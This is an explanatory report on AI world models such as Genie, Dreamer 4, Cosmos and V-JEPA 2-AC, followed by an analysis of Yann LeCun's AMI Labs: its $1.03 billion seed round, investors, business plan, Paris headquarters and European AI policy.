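Genie 3 does not store the objects in its worlds, so when a user turns back to a wall, it has to draw the same wall again. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reports that the model uses up to a minute of earlier detail to do this, and that its worlds stay consistent for "multiple minutes". TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) notes that agents in these worlds could do little except move around, that interactions among several agents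 remained a research problem, and that the model could not reproduce real places accurately.

For its first months, only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3, the best-known interactive world model. On 29 January 2026, Google opened it to US subscribers to its most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026), in the same month that AMI introduced itself.

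Genie 4 followed on 27 October. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, better physics, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models among the additions. Eligible subscribers got access on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). It is unclear how much longer the new worlds last than Genie 3's. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) gives a limit of two minutes, double Genie 3's, but DeepMind had already claimed several minutes for Genie 3. The one-minute figure for Genie 3 may refer to how far back its memory goes.

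Genie is also used outside entertainment. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, adapted Genie 3 into a model for training its cars, VentureBeat reports.

### Dreamer 4 and practice inside a model

Dreamer 4 is also from Google DeepMind, but it is for training agents. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published it in September 2025 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It revives the "dream" training of Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system on a much larger scale.

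The system learned to play the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict how the picture changes after each mouse movement and key press. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the player's actions.
2. A policy, the network that chooses actions, learned to imitate the players. Another part of the system learned to recognise when the player had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe.
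3. The policy then practised inside the world model. It chose an action, the world model predicted the result, and training made the choices that led to completed tasks more likely.

The researchers then tested the policy in the actual game, which it had never played. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 actions in a row, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, though it completed easier steps far more often.

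Dreamer 4 does its computationally heavy prediction during training. When it plays, its policy picks an action immediately, without search, much like the fast mode in LeCun's 2022 design. But an unfamiliar task may need more training, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needed only a new goal photograph.

In January 2026 Dreamer 4 was a research result, not a product, but the Dreamer approach had a longer track record in control than JEPA. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier DreamerV3 worked in more than 150 environments without manual adjustment, and that a related system, DayDreamer, learned on a real robot. By June 2026 they had catalogued 29 systems that predict in a compact learned space, as the early Dreamer models do.

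### Cosmos and artificial training data

Nvidia's Cosmos, introduced in January 2025, is a family of models for companies that build robots and self-driving cars. It takes text, images or video and predicts further video, and developers can train it on their own recordings so that it responds to a machine's actions.

Cosmos is mainly used to generate situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. Suppose a child runs in front of a test car once in every million kilometres. To record a thousand such cases, a developer would have to drive a billion kilometres and hope that the car braked each time. Cosmos can instead generate many versions with different streets, weather and lighting. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* makes the same case for robots, since companies cannot afford to have people operate robot arms by hand for every movement they want the machine to learn. Generated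 footage is useful only if the child and car move as they would on the street, because a car trained on footage in which vehicles stop too quickly would learn to brake too late.

Others have built generators just for driving. Wang and colleagues describe GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, as an early example.

Developers have also begun to use Cosmos to control robots directly. Wang and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy, in which one model both predicts video and outputs actions. This is closer to AMI's intended use than Nvidia's work on artificial data was.

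### A cup pushed off a table

A cup is pushed off an 80-centimetre-high table at half a metre per second. It falls for about 0.4 seconds and lands about 20 centimetres from the table. Each approach would handle the push differently.

With a Gaussian-splat scene, most of the work falls to other software:

1. A model such as Marble turns a photograph of the kitchen into particles and a simple mesh.
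2. A developer separates the cup from the table, because the two may be parts of one continuous surface, and sets the cup's weight and friction.
3. A physics engine, a program that applies Newton's laws, calculates the slide and the fall.
4. The computer moves the cup's particles along the calculated path and draws them from whatever angle the viewer chooses.

The engine calculates the fall exactly for the scene it receives, but the scene may be wrong. World Labs warns in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that generated shapes can look correct and still have the wrong scale. If the generated table were twice as high as it should be, the fall would last 0.57 seconds. The cup would also land intact unless somebody had programmed it to break.

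An action-conditioned video generator needs none of this preparation:

1. It receives the recent frames and the action, a push to the right.
2. It starts the next frame as random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the earlier frames and the action, until a clear picture remains.
3. It adds that picture to the earlier frames and repeats. At 24 frames per second, the fall takes about ten frames.

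The cup may shatter convincingly and spill tea across the floor, because the training videos contained breaking cups. If the generator ran again, the cup might bounce. The program contains neither the law of gravity nor a number for the cup's speed, so software that needed the speed would have to estimate it from the pictures. Genie 3 might not have let the user push the cup, because it allowed only limited actions.

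An action-conditioned JEPA would turn the first frame into an embedding. From that embedding and the push, its predictor would predict the embedding a moment later, then repeat the process from its own output, without producing video of the cup falling. If the goal were a photograph of a tidy table, the predicted embedding would be far from the photograph's, so the planner would choose another action. Ideally, the embedding would record that the cup had left the table and omit the pattern of the spilled tea. A JEPA without a latent variable, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, could make only one prediction, which might fall somewhere between a broken cup and a whole one.

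A Dreamer agent would push the cup many times inside its world model during training, lose reward each time the cup fell, and learn to leave it alone.

### How the approaches compare

The closest thing to a direct comparison of two of these approaches is Meta's 2025 robot-arm test. V-JEPA 2-AC planned much faster than Cosmos and was the only one of the two to pick up and place objects. Meta both built V-JEPA 2-AC and ran the test, so the result supports JEPA for that task but doesn't settle which approach is better.

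| Approach | What a person sees | Cost of comparing many actions | Physical accuracy | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scene with a physics engine (Marble, Atlas) | The scene from any angle | Usually low, once the scene is ready | Good if the shapes, scale and weights are right | Public products |
| Interactive video (Genie) | Video that responds to the user | High | Often convincing, without guarantees | Subscription |
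| Practice inside a model (Dreamer 4) | Predicted video | High in training, low in use | Good enough to learn many Minecraft tasks | Research system |
| Video for training data (Cosmos) | Video | Four minutes per action in Meta's test | Often convincing, without guarantees | Models for developers |
| JEPA (V-JEPA 2-AC) | Nothing, unless a separate network draws it | 16 seconds per action in Meta's test | Good enough to move a cup in 16 of 20 attempts | Research models |

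Real-time video generation impresses viewers but is slow for planning. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 8,000 candidate actions before each movement. A model that generated one second of video for each candidate in turn, in real time, would take more than two hours. Using more processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Most published tests of the generators do not measure physics. World Labs, for example, tested Atlas against five specialised models at reconstructing 3D shapes from a few photographs. Atlas's average error was 2.5% of the distance to each point, compared with 2.9% for the best competitor. On photographs of small objects its error was 0.9%, or about 9 millimetres for a point on a cup one metre away. On street scenes it was 6%, or 1.2 metres at a distance of 20 metres, about the same as the best competitor's.

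World Labs also hired outside raters to compare how well Atlas and five video generators followed a camera path. The raters preferred Atlas in 75 to 94% of votes, depending on the opponent. But Atlas received the exact path as numbers, while the others received a description in words because they accept nothing more precise. Both tests measure where things are and how the camera moves, not whether a model can predict physical events such as where a falling cup will land.

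The broadest evidence on physical behaviour comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared world models with conventional simulators. They describe objects that appear or vanish, shapes that drift over long sequences, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different results at different times. They attribute these faults to the models learning how scenes usually look and change in the training data. VentureBeat's description of Genie 3 as its own physics engine is therefore too generous.

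They also checked whether other software could read facts about the simulated world, such as an object's position or weight, while the simulation was running. Only 6 of 163 systems allowed this. Conventional physics engines routinely provide this information, and developers need it to check automatically whether, for example, a robot dropped a cup. JEPA has the same problem, because the numbers in an embedding have no agreed meaning.

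### The dispute over generating video

LeCun set out his main objection in February 2024, when OpenAI's Sora was attracting attention for its realistic clips. He argued that a video generator has to produce only one believable video out of an enormous number of possible ones, whereas a world model has to predict what will follow from a particular situation and action. A clip of a falling cup looks right whether the cup lands 20 or 40 centimetres from the table, but a robot trying to catch the cup needs to know where it will land. He also thought it pointless to generate every pixel of a future just to decide what to do.

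Li's company, World Labs, accepts much of this. In its essay on the term "world model", it classes Genie 3 and one of its own earlier systems as renderers, whose output is meant for human eyes, and says such output "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". Unlike LeCun, however, it concludes that models should produce accurate shapes and physics, from which both pictures and actions can follow. World Labs sells such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, as LeCun has in his.

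The objection was stronger against Sora, which produced a finished clip from a description, than it is against newer generators. Genie has to respond to what the user does, so it must learn something about the consequences of actions. Wang and colleagues recount that the first Genie model learned a set of possible actions from internet videos that contained no record of anyone's inputs.

Dreamer 4 is a more serious answer because it tests whether its world model's dynamics are useful. Its policy, trained in that model, completed long tasks in the actual game. If the model had been wrong about which tool breaks which block, the policy would have learned habits that failed there. Dreamer 4 learned from pixels, so learning to reconstruct images does not prevent a system from learning how a world works.

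The result has limits. Most attempts failed to find a diamond, and the training recordings came from the same game as the test. Minecraft also has fixed rules and a world made of blocks, whereas a kitchen contains liquids, cloth and people that might interact in more ways than anyone can record. DayDreamer shows that learning inside a model can transfer to a physical robot, but its model made predictions in a compact learned space, which is closer to the approach LeCun recommends than Genie's video is.

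Dreamer 4 also resembles a JEPA, because it compresses each frame before predicting the next. The main difference is that its compressed version must keep enough detail to redraw the picture. Evidence on whether that requirement hurts performance is mixed. Reconstructing pixels made DINO-WM worse at planning, but V-JEPA recognised movement about equally well whether it was trained to predict pixels or compressed representations.

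LeCun's argument about computation has held up better than his argument about understanding, at least for systems that compare thousands of actions before each move. It applies less to an agent that practises inside a generator and then acts without it. Long, expensive training could be worthwhile for a factory robot that repeats one job for years. A household robot that gets a new request every few minutes would benefit more from planning, provided that its model is accurate enough.

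## The $1.03 billion seed round and the business plan

AMI Labs announced its first funding round on 10 March 2026, less than three months after its founders registered the company. It raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) and had nothing to sell. It had roughly ten employees at launch, according to *AMI Labs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, so it raised about $100 million per employee.

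### The price

The $3.5 billion valuation in most headlines is pre-money, according to Bloomberg and Cathay Capital, which means it excludes the new investment. After the investment, AMI was worth 3.50 + 1.03 = $4.53 billion on paper, so the new investors should own 1.03 ÷ 4.53 of it, or about 23%. WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World* gives the $3.5 billion without this explanation, and a reader who assumed it included the new money would calculate a share of 29%.

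In December the company had reportedly hoped to raise €500 million at a valuation of €3 billion. If that valuation was also pre-money, investors would have received about 14% of the company. By March the amount had grown by almost 80% but the valuation had hardly changed, so the existing shareholders gave up a larger share.

The 23% is an estimate because AMI has not published the terms. Investors in start-ups often negotiate a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold. If AMI granted one and later sold itself for $1.5 billion, the new investors could take $1.03 billion, or 69% of the price, instead of the roughly $340 million that a 23% share would bring. New shares for employees would reduce everyone's percentage. The investors' share of the votes may also differ from their share of the company, since AMI's early articles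 allowed some shares to carry ten votes.

### The investors

Five firms led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital had already backed Nabla, LeBrun's previous company. Denis Barrier, the head of Cathay Innovation, said his first discussion with LeBrun about AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who already trusted each other. AMI had no product, so investors had to judge the founders and the published research.

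AMI's *Official launch* (2026) names more than 20 other backers. They include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, the advertising group Publicis, and Sea, which owns the online marketplace Shopee. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, took part, as did several French family holding companies. The individual backers include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the investors Mark Cuban and Jim Breyer, the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

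The list is incomplete. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, reports that the Abu Dhabi investment firm Shorooq also joined the round. Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund* names AMI among the first six investments of a fund that Shorooq set up with Presight, an AI company listed in Abu Dhabi. Even if the fund had split all of its $100 million equally among those six, it would own less than 0.4% of AMI. The venture capital firm Bitkraft also lists AMI in its portfolio, under "Immersive Technology" (*AMI Labs*).

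Some investors could gain from AMI even if their shares never rise in value. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use for training. LeCun told WIRED that Toyota and Samsung will be among AMI's first partners, and early access to its research might be worth paying for. Their participation gives AMI a route into factories and consumer devices, but it is weaker evidence of confidence in the business than the same amount from a purely financial investor. Bezos has been assembling a team for his own AI venture, Project Prometheus, according to The French Tech Journal.

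### Why a seed round of this size is unusual

A seed round is usually a start-up's first substantial outside investment. It typically brings in a few million dollars, enough to build a first version of a product. If that goes well, the founders raise more money at a higher share price. Raising money in stages lets investors stop funding the company if the work disappoints, and lets founders sell fewer shares while the share price is low.

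AMI raised at once what a startup would usually raise over several rounds. This suits basic research, which may have few results to show after 18 months even if it is going well. But unless the undisclosed terms release the money in steps, the investors gave up the usual chance to check progress before investing more.

LeCun called the $1.03 billion round "probably the largest [seed round] for a European company" (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines That Understand*). Crunchbase News, which tracks start-up funding, also ranked it first in Europe.

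AMI's seed round was smaller than that of Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion by July 2025, five months after it started and before it had a product. That deal valued the company at $12 billion, more than two and a half times AMI's valuation after its own round. Thinking Machines has since released a language model and entered talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion Valuation*.

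Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, is closer to AMI's field. In October 2026 it still had no revenue and was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). A month earlier, Emulate, a world-model start-up founded by researchers who had worked on Google DeepMind's Genie, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

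AMI's price is therefore weak evidence about JEPA in particular. Investors were paying billions for well-known research teams regardless of their method, and AMI was one of the cheaper ones.

### What the money is for

Cathay Capital says the money is for long-term research, hiring in several countries and developing reliable systems. Nobody has published a budget. Sacra gives an early hiring target of 30 to 50 people and expects the company to train on video before testing anything with industrial partners. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, also describes models that learn mainly from visual data.

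Training on video takes a lot of computing, which could easily cost more than the staff. If AMI employed 50 people at an average cost of $1 million each per year and spent another $150 million a year on computing and data, the round would last about five years. Training much larger models would use up the money sooner.

LeCun told WIRED that he could pursue world models "faster, cheaper, and better" outside Meta, partly because he could share the development costs with other companies.

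### How AMI plans to earn money

The intended customers are in manufacturing, biomedicine, robotics and other industries with a lot of data. LeCun's example is an aircraft engine. AMI could build a realistic model of one and work with the manufacturer to make the engine more efficient, cleaner or more reliable.

Such a model might take the engine's temperatures, pressures and fuel flow, together with a proposed setting, and predict what the setting would do. Suppose the current setting burns 1,000 kg of fuel an hour at 900 °C, while the model predicts 980 kg at 960 °C for a second setting and 990 kg at 930 °C for a third. If the engine must stay below 950 °C, the planner should choose the third. The training data would come from the manufacturer's own sensors, because internet video doesn't record the pressure inside a turbine. AMI would therefore need a partner before it could train the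 model.

Later, LeCun wants to build a "universal world model" that would help companies in any industry. The two stages could conflict, because partners pay to have their own problems solved, and a researcher who spends a year on one manufacturer's engine may learn little that applies to a hospital. But working with several industries would show which parts of a model carry over from one to another, which AMI needs to know before it can build a universal one.

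AMI plans to license its technology to industrial partners while supporting open publications and open-source software, according to TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup* (January 2026). A company can do both if it publishes its general methods and charges for models adapted to a customer's private data. An engine manufacturer, for example, would pay for a model of its engine, while anyone could read how the encoder works. AMI has not said what it will publish and what it will sell. A rival with more computing power could use the published methods to train a better model, so the business depends on AMI having something that isn't in its papers, such as its partners' data or its researchers' experience.

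LeCun's reasons for openness are political as well as scientific. He argues that AI is too powerful for any one private company to control. He told WIRED that no head of an AI company, himself included, "has any legitimacy to decide for society" which uses are good or bad.

### When to expect a product

Published accounts of the timetable differ. AI News, a trade website, gave the most specific estimate in April 2026.

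| Date | Source | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | LeCun, in WIRED | AMI will release its first models quickly, but most people will not notice them |
| 10 March 2026 | Hawley | By AMI's own admission, no product or revenue is likely in the near term |
| 23 April 2026 | AI News | No saleable product for around five years |
| Undated | Sacra | Commercial use is a goal for several years ahead |

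LeCun's statement is compatible with the others because a research model is not the same as a product. A laboratory can release a model within months for other researchers to test, before any company is ready to trust it with an engine. The five-year estimate would put a saleable product in about 2031, around the time the seed money would run out on the illustrative budget above. AMI would probably have to raise more money before it had much revenue to show investors.

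### The company in late 2026

AMI has grown since March. The French Tech Journal has published profiles of roughly three dozen people who appear to work there, including interns, so the company has probably reached its early hiring target. Many came from Meta. One had worked on Meta's SAM 2 and SAM 3, which pick out objects in images and video, and others had worked on generating video. The recruits also include a robotics researcher from Eindhoven and a scientist from the drug company Genentech, whose background suits AMI's interest in biomedicine. At least two are also assistant professors, one at Imperial College London and the other at Rice University.

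These researchers have published steadily. The French Tech Journal's coverage up to about November includes new JEPA methods for video, a model that plans at several levels of detail, and a robot planner that succeeded in 70% of attempts to pick up and place objects. LeCun has kept his promise of early models, at least for research, but the coverage mentions no commercial product.

In October, AMI also signed memoranda of understanding with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and with Analog, a company in G42's portfolio, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs*. Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together without committing either side to buy anything, so they are weaker evidence of demand than contracts would be.

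Trademark filings are even weaker evidence. AMI had made at least 11 in France by the autumn. One, for the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence Robotics", covers cloud platforms, data analysis, business consulting and professional networking, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI filed for a trademark for “Advanced Machine Intelligence Robotics”*. Companies often claim more categories than they expect to use, so the filing shows that AMI wants to keep its options open but not which it will choose.

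AMI has not announced a second funding round. A news item from the autumn says "AMI Labs, a Zurich-based robotics startup" raised $30 million with LeCun's backing, but it appears to confuse AMI with another company.

### Secrecy and open research

During a panel at the All In conference in September 2026, a journalist pressed Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, on what the company was making. Rabbat answered that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, recounts the exchange. It also reports that even Alex de Vigan, whose company Physicl supplies data for world models, knew little about how the developers would use it.

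According to the article, these companies are hiding from competitors in a "dark forest", a term for the science-fiction idea that civilisations stay silent because any signal might attract an attacker. That could be true of particular products, but it's less convincing for AMI's general direction, because LeCun has described the design in public since 2022 and Google DeepMind, Nvidia and others already have world models of their own. AMI may have no settled product plan to hide. Manufacturing, medicine, robotics and wearable devices are very different markets, and a company that expected to sell something soon would probably have narrowed them down.

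Rabbat's silence doesn't break AMI's promise of openness, which covered publications and software. The company has kept that promise so far. It has published papers, and one of its researchers, Quentin Le Lidec, helped create an open-source platform for building and testing world models. However, some of the research involves universities, where scientists would expect to publish anyway. The promise will be harder to keep when AMI trains a large, expensive model or builds one from a partner's confidential data. It would then have to choose between releasing work that competitors could use and withholding results that other scientists need to check its claims.

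AMI has a practical reason to keep publishing. Many of its researchers came from FAIR, where staff had resented tighter rules on publication before LeCun left. If Toyota or Samsung asked for similar limits, AMI might find it harder to keep the researchers its investors were backing.

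## Paris as headquarters and the company's place in European AI

AMI Labs is a French company headquartered in Paris, and the French government has welcomed it as a national success. But its executive chairman still lives in New York, and in the spring of 2026 most of its known researchers worked outside Europe.

### Why LeCun chose Paris

In December 2025, LeCun complained that generative AI had hypnotized Silicon Valley and said that work on alternatives had to happen "outside of Silicon Valley, in Paris". Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) reports his reasons. He wanted research groups around the world, "particularly in Europe where there is a lot of talent", and thought many European researchers did not reach their full potential because they lacked the right environment.

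At LeCun's urging, Facebook opened a branch of FAIR in Paris in 2015, and a team there later built the first Llama. Two members of that team, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to co-found Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models. The Paris lab had been training researchers for ten years by the time LeCun left Meta.

Pim de Witte, a Dutch entrepreneur who shared the stage with LeCun that December, also praised Europe's researchers. His start-up, General Intuition, trains AI agents on video game clips. In The French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Bets on Paris, Not Palo Alto, for AI's Next Revolution*, he credited FAIR and Google DeepMind with concentrating world-model specialists in Europe. He found hiring easier there than in the US, where many people are still "very LLM-pilled". Both men were recruiting in Europe at the time, which gave them a reason to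 praise its researchers.

Paris also has engineering schools and public laboratories. According to Dartmouth, LeCun has a diploma from ESIEE, one of the engineering schools, and a 1987 doctorate from Sorbonne University. LeBrun studied at two other engineering schools. Basile Terver, a doctoral student, divides his time between AMI and Inria, France's national computer science institute. Willy Chung of Sorbonne University began his doctorate at FAIR and is finishing it at AMI.

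LeCun's remaining reason was political. He said that American companies were closing off their research while China produced the best freely available language models. He wanted models that anyone could modify and that did not reflect the Chinese government's political views. This is an argument for an open laboratory outside both countries, but it does not favor Paris over London or Zurich.

### Who works where

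LeCun kept his post at New York University, where he teaches one class a year, and TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that he would stay in New York. Entrepreneur Loop's *The ‘Maverick’ Founder* gives LeBrun's reasons for the offices outside France: LeCun teaches in New York, Michael Rabbat lives in Montreal, and Singapore has researchers to hire and is close to future clients in Asia.

The French Tech Journal's staff chart, compiled from public announcements and LinkedIn profiles, listed 27 people by May 2026. The table leaves out LeCun, whom the chart places in both Paris and New York.

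| Office | People | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | LeBrun, Laurent Solly, Pascale Fung, three doctoral students, and four people in engineering management, IT and administration |
| New York | 10 | Saining Xie, the head of pretraining, seven other researchers and engineers, and a director of operations |
| Singapore | 4 | Min Lin and three researchers |
| Montreal | 2 | Rabbat and a research engineer |

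Of the 19 researchers, nine were in New York and only four, including three students, were in Paris. The head of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw data, was also in New York. This suggests that the company was managed from Paris while its research was centred in New York.

The chart is incomplete, and the balance may have changed since. In March the Dutch technology site IO+ reported that AMI had a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months. It is unclear which offices the later recruits joined.

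### The investors and two governments

The French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs — Investor & Team Explorer* lists 33 firms and institutions that invested in AMI's $1.03 billion round. At least 19 are European, and 14 of those are French if Cathay Innovation, which has offices on several continents, counts as French. Three of the five lead investors are European: Cathay, HV Capital of Munich, and Hiro Capital of London and Luxembourg. (Nick Clegg is a partner at Hiro, which may explain why heise online took him for a co-founder of AMI.)

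The French industrial investors could also become customers. They include the Dassault family's aviation and defence group, the investment arm of the shipping company CMA CGM, and the Mulliez family, which owns the Auchan supermarkets and the sports retailer Decathlon. C4 Ventures, another European backer, says it wants to strengthen Europe's role in AI.

LeCun told journalists that demand was high enough for AMI to choose its backers, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's decision to turn to American and Asian investors was not due to European refusals.

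Nobody has published the size of each investor's stake in AMI, so the share owned by European investors is not publicly known. Together, the investors in the round should own about 23%, and the founders, employees and any earlier shareholders own the rest. The French Tech Journal's *AMI* (2026), a review of the company's filings, found that the founders kept strong control despite the size of the round. Three of the seven founders work in Paris, three work on other continents and LeCun divides his time. Dana Settle of Greycroft, a New York investment firm, has a seat on the board.

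The French state owns part of AMI through a fund run by Bpifrance, the public investment bank. President Emmanuel Macron said he was proud that LeCun had chosen Paris and promised, "We will do everything we can to ensure his success from France." On 15 June 2026 the economy ministry announced that AMI had joined the Next40, an official list of France's 40 most innovative start-ups, as Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports. The list confers prestige, but the Bpifrance investment is the only French public money that AMI is known to have received. AMI's chief operating officer, Solly, also has experience in French politics, as he was chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy before Sarkozy became president.

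Singapore's government has a stake in AMI through its investment company, Temasek. The country's Economic Development Board, which tries to attract foreign companies, published an account of the funding round. In it, LeCun calls Singapore "a very important location for us," praises its researchers, and says that AMI has partners there and elsewhere in Asia, but does not name them. The account describes investments by Temasek and Sea but no grants. AMI's link with Sea is scientific as well as financial, because Lin, who runs the Singapore office, previously worked there.

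### Mistral and General Intuition

Mistral sells language models and competes directly with OpenAI, whereas AMI is trying to replace the method behind them and has nothing to sell yet. Mistral has also raised more money, including €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. AMI was worth about €3.9 billion, a third as much, after its own round six months later.

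Mistral has shown that some European customers will pay for AI that American companies do not control. Sacra's *AMI Labs non-US non-China AI alternative* says that Mistral won these customers with computing in Europe and private deployments, which run on the customer's own systems. Sacra expects AMI to benefit from the same demand. That seems plausible for hospitals and aircraft makers, but a customer who needs a working system today can buy one from Mistral but not from AMI.

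The two companies may not compete much even when AMI has a product. A factory could use a language model to answer questions about its maintenance manuals and a world model to control its furnaces.

General Intuition is closer to AMI in its research. Like AMI, it is only partly European, with a Dutch founder, de Witte, and some recruiting in Europe. It has raised $134 million, about an eighth as much as AMI. Its main asset is a large collection of video game recordings from de Witte's previous company, Medal, for which he refused a $500 million offer from OpenAI. A game recording can show both what a player did and what happened next, which is the information an action-conditioned world model needs. V-JEPA 2-AC learned about actions from just 62 hours of robot recordings. AMI has announced no comparable collection and plans to work with industrial partners, who may be slow to share their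 data.

### Could a different method give Europe the lead?

Europe is unlikely to overtake the US by building larger language models. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, while the US had about 72%. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), published by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, criticises the EU for largely copying the American strategy of building computing infrastructure and pursuing AGI while investing much less than the US.

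AMI would avoid this contest if LeCun's method needed less computing. He says that training a world model takes a few thousand GPUs (AI training chips), far fewer than a leading language model needs. If each GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and cabling, a cluster of 3,000 would cost $120 million, which AMI could pay from its seed round. A cluster of 100,000 would cost $4 billion, almost as much as the company was worth in March.

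Europe also has many potential customers in industries that cannot tolerate unreliable software. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, names manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, and argues that companies in these industries will make little use of AI until they can trust it. LeCun also thinks Europe could have an advantage in the next phase of AI, according to the introduction to a Handelsblatt interview, *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026).

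The claim about computing is the weakest part of this case. LeCun made it in December 2025, before anyone had tried to train a very large JEPA for robots. In October 2026 a project called RoboJEPA enlarged the predictor to 8 billion parameters, about 27 times the size of V-JEPA 2-AC's, and reported that planning improved predictably with more computing, according to The French Tech Journal. The result is encouraging for JEPA but less so for Europe, because if more computing keeps producing better planners, the companies with the most chips will again have an advantage.

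Europe has competition in world models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and World Labs, which can all use the methods AMI publishes. Any advantage from European industry is still hypothetical, since apart from Nabla, the partners AMI has named are mostly Asian: Toyota, Samsung and G42.

### Dependence on America, later funding and regulation

European AI companies also depend on decisions made in Washington. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, says that a single US administrative order cut off European authorities, companies and research institutions from important AI models, without any public explanation. As a European supplier, AMI would reduce this risk for its customers, but only partly, because many of its researchers work under US law and it will probably train its models on American chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, is also an AMI shareholder.

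AMI may need several billion dollars more, and few of its European backers could provide that. Resonance, a French fund that invested in AMI, has €50 million in total. Eurazeo manages about €35 billion but spreads it over many companies. A later round would probably bring in more American, Asian or Gulf money. An American company could also try to buy AMI, as AMD is buying World Labs, although the founders' control would make this difficult without their consent.

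European regulation could both help and hinder AMI. Sacra expects the EU's AI Act to favour systems whose behaviour can be documented and limited by their makers, and AMI promises to build such systems. One estimate puts a saleable product in 2031 at the earliest. The Act's duties for high-risk systems should all apply by then, so AMI can design for them from the start.

Privacy law may cause trouble sooner. World models learn from video and recordings of movement, and footage of identifiable people is personal data under EU law. Two weeks after AMI's funding round, Chatellier wrote his article on world models for the French data protection authority, and he followed it with a second on the risks created by how much data they need. The wearable assistants that Fung wants to build would film everyone their users met, so they would raise many more privacy questions than a model of an aircraft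 engine, which would raise few.

### LeCun's appeals to the EU

LeCun has argued for simpler European rules since before he founded AMI. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he signed the September 2024 open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy* (2024) reports that the signatories wanted quick, consistent decisions that would let companies train AI on European data. Meta also signed, and had an obvious commercial interest because it holds a great deal of such data.

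The heads of Mistral, Airbus, Siemens and four other European companies made similar complaints in 2026. They criticised overlapping EU rules and asked for changes that would make mergers easier, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

On 18 November 2026, LeCun joined a broader appeal, an open letter from a group called The54 to the EU's national leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The group's name stands for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, though 59 people signed, including LeCun (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*). The group invited the signatories personally and describes itself as informal and non-partisan, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

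In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), the signatories ask the EU to:

- simplify its digital rules and let a company incorporate once for all member states, with consistent treatment of employees' stock options;
- steer pension and insurance savings into funds for growing European companies, and have governments buy European technology;
- reserve money for AI in the 2028–2034 budget, "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing";
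- create independent AI research institutes with their own computing;
- adopt a strategy for competing in AI.

They give no figure for the budget. Their deadline is real because the EU is negotiating that budget now and the next one will not begin until 2035.

AMI could benefit from most of these measures, particularly from larger European funds when it next needs money, so LeCun has a financial interest in the appeal, as do the other founders who signed. The letter argues partly by comparing Europe's spending on AI infrastructure with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing this year. LeCun has tried to avoid that argument for AMI, saying world models can succeed with a few thousand GPUs. The two positions are compatible if the money is for European AI as a whole, including Mistral's language models. But a government that accepted LeCun's technical argument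 would spend less on giant data centres and more on research groups trying different methods.

The signatories also want the EU to direct its current IT budgets to "European AI providers". Officials would have to decide what makes a provider European. AMI would easily qualify if the criterion were headquarters, since it is based in Paris, but its case would be less clear if the criterion were where its researchers work.

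## LeJEPA and LeWorldModel, a simpler way to train

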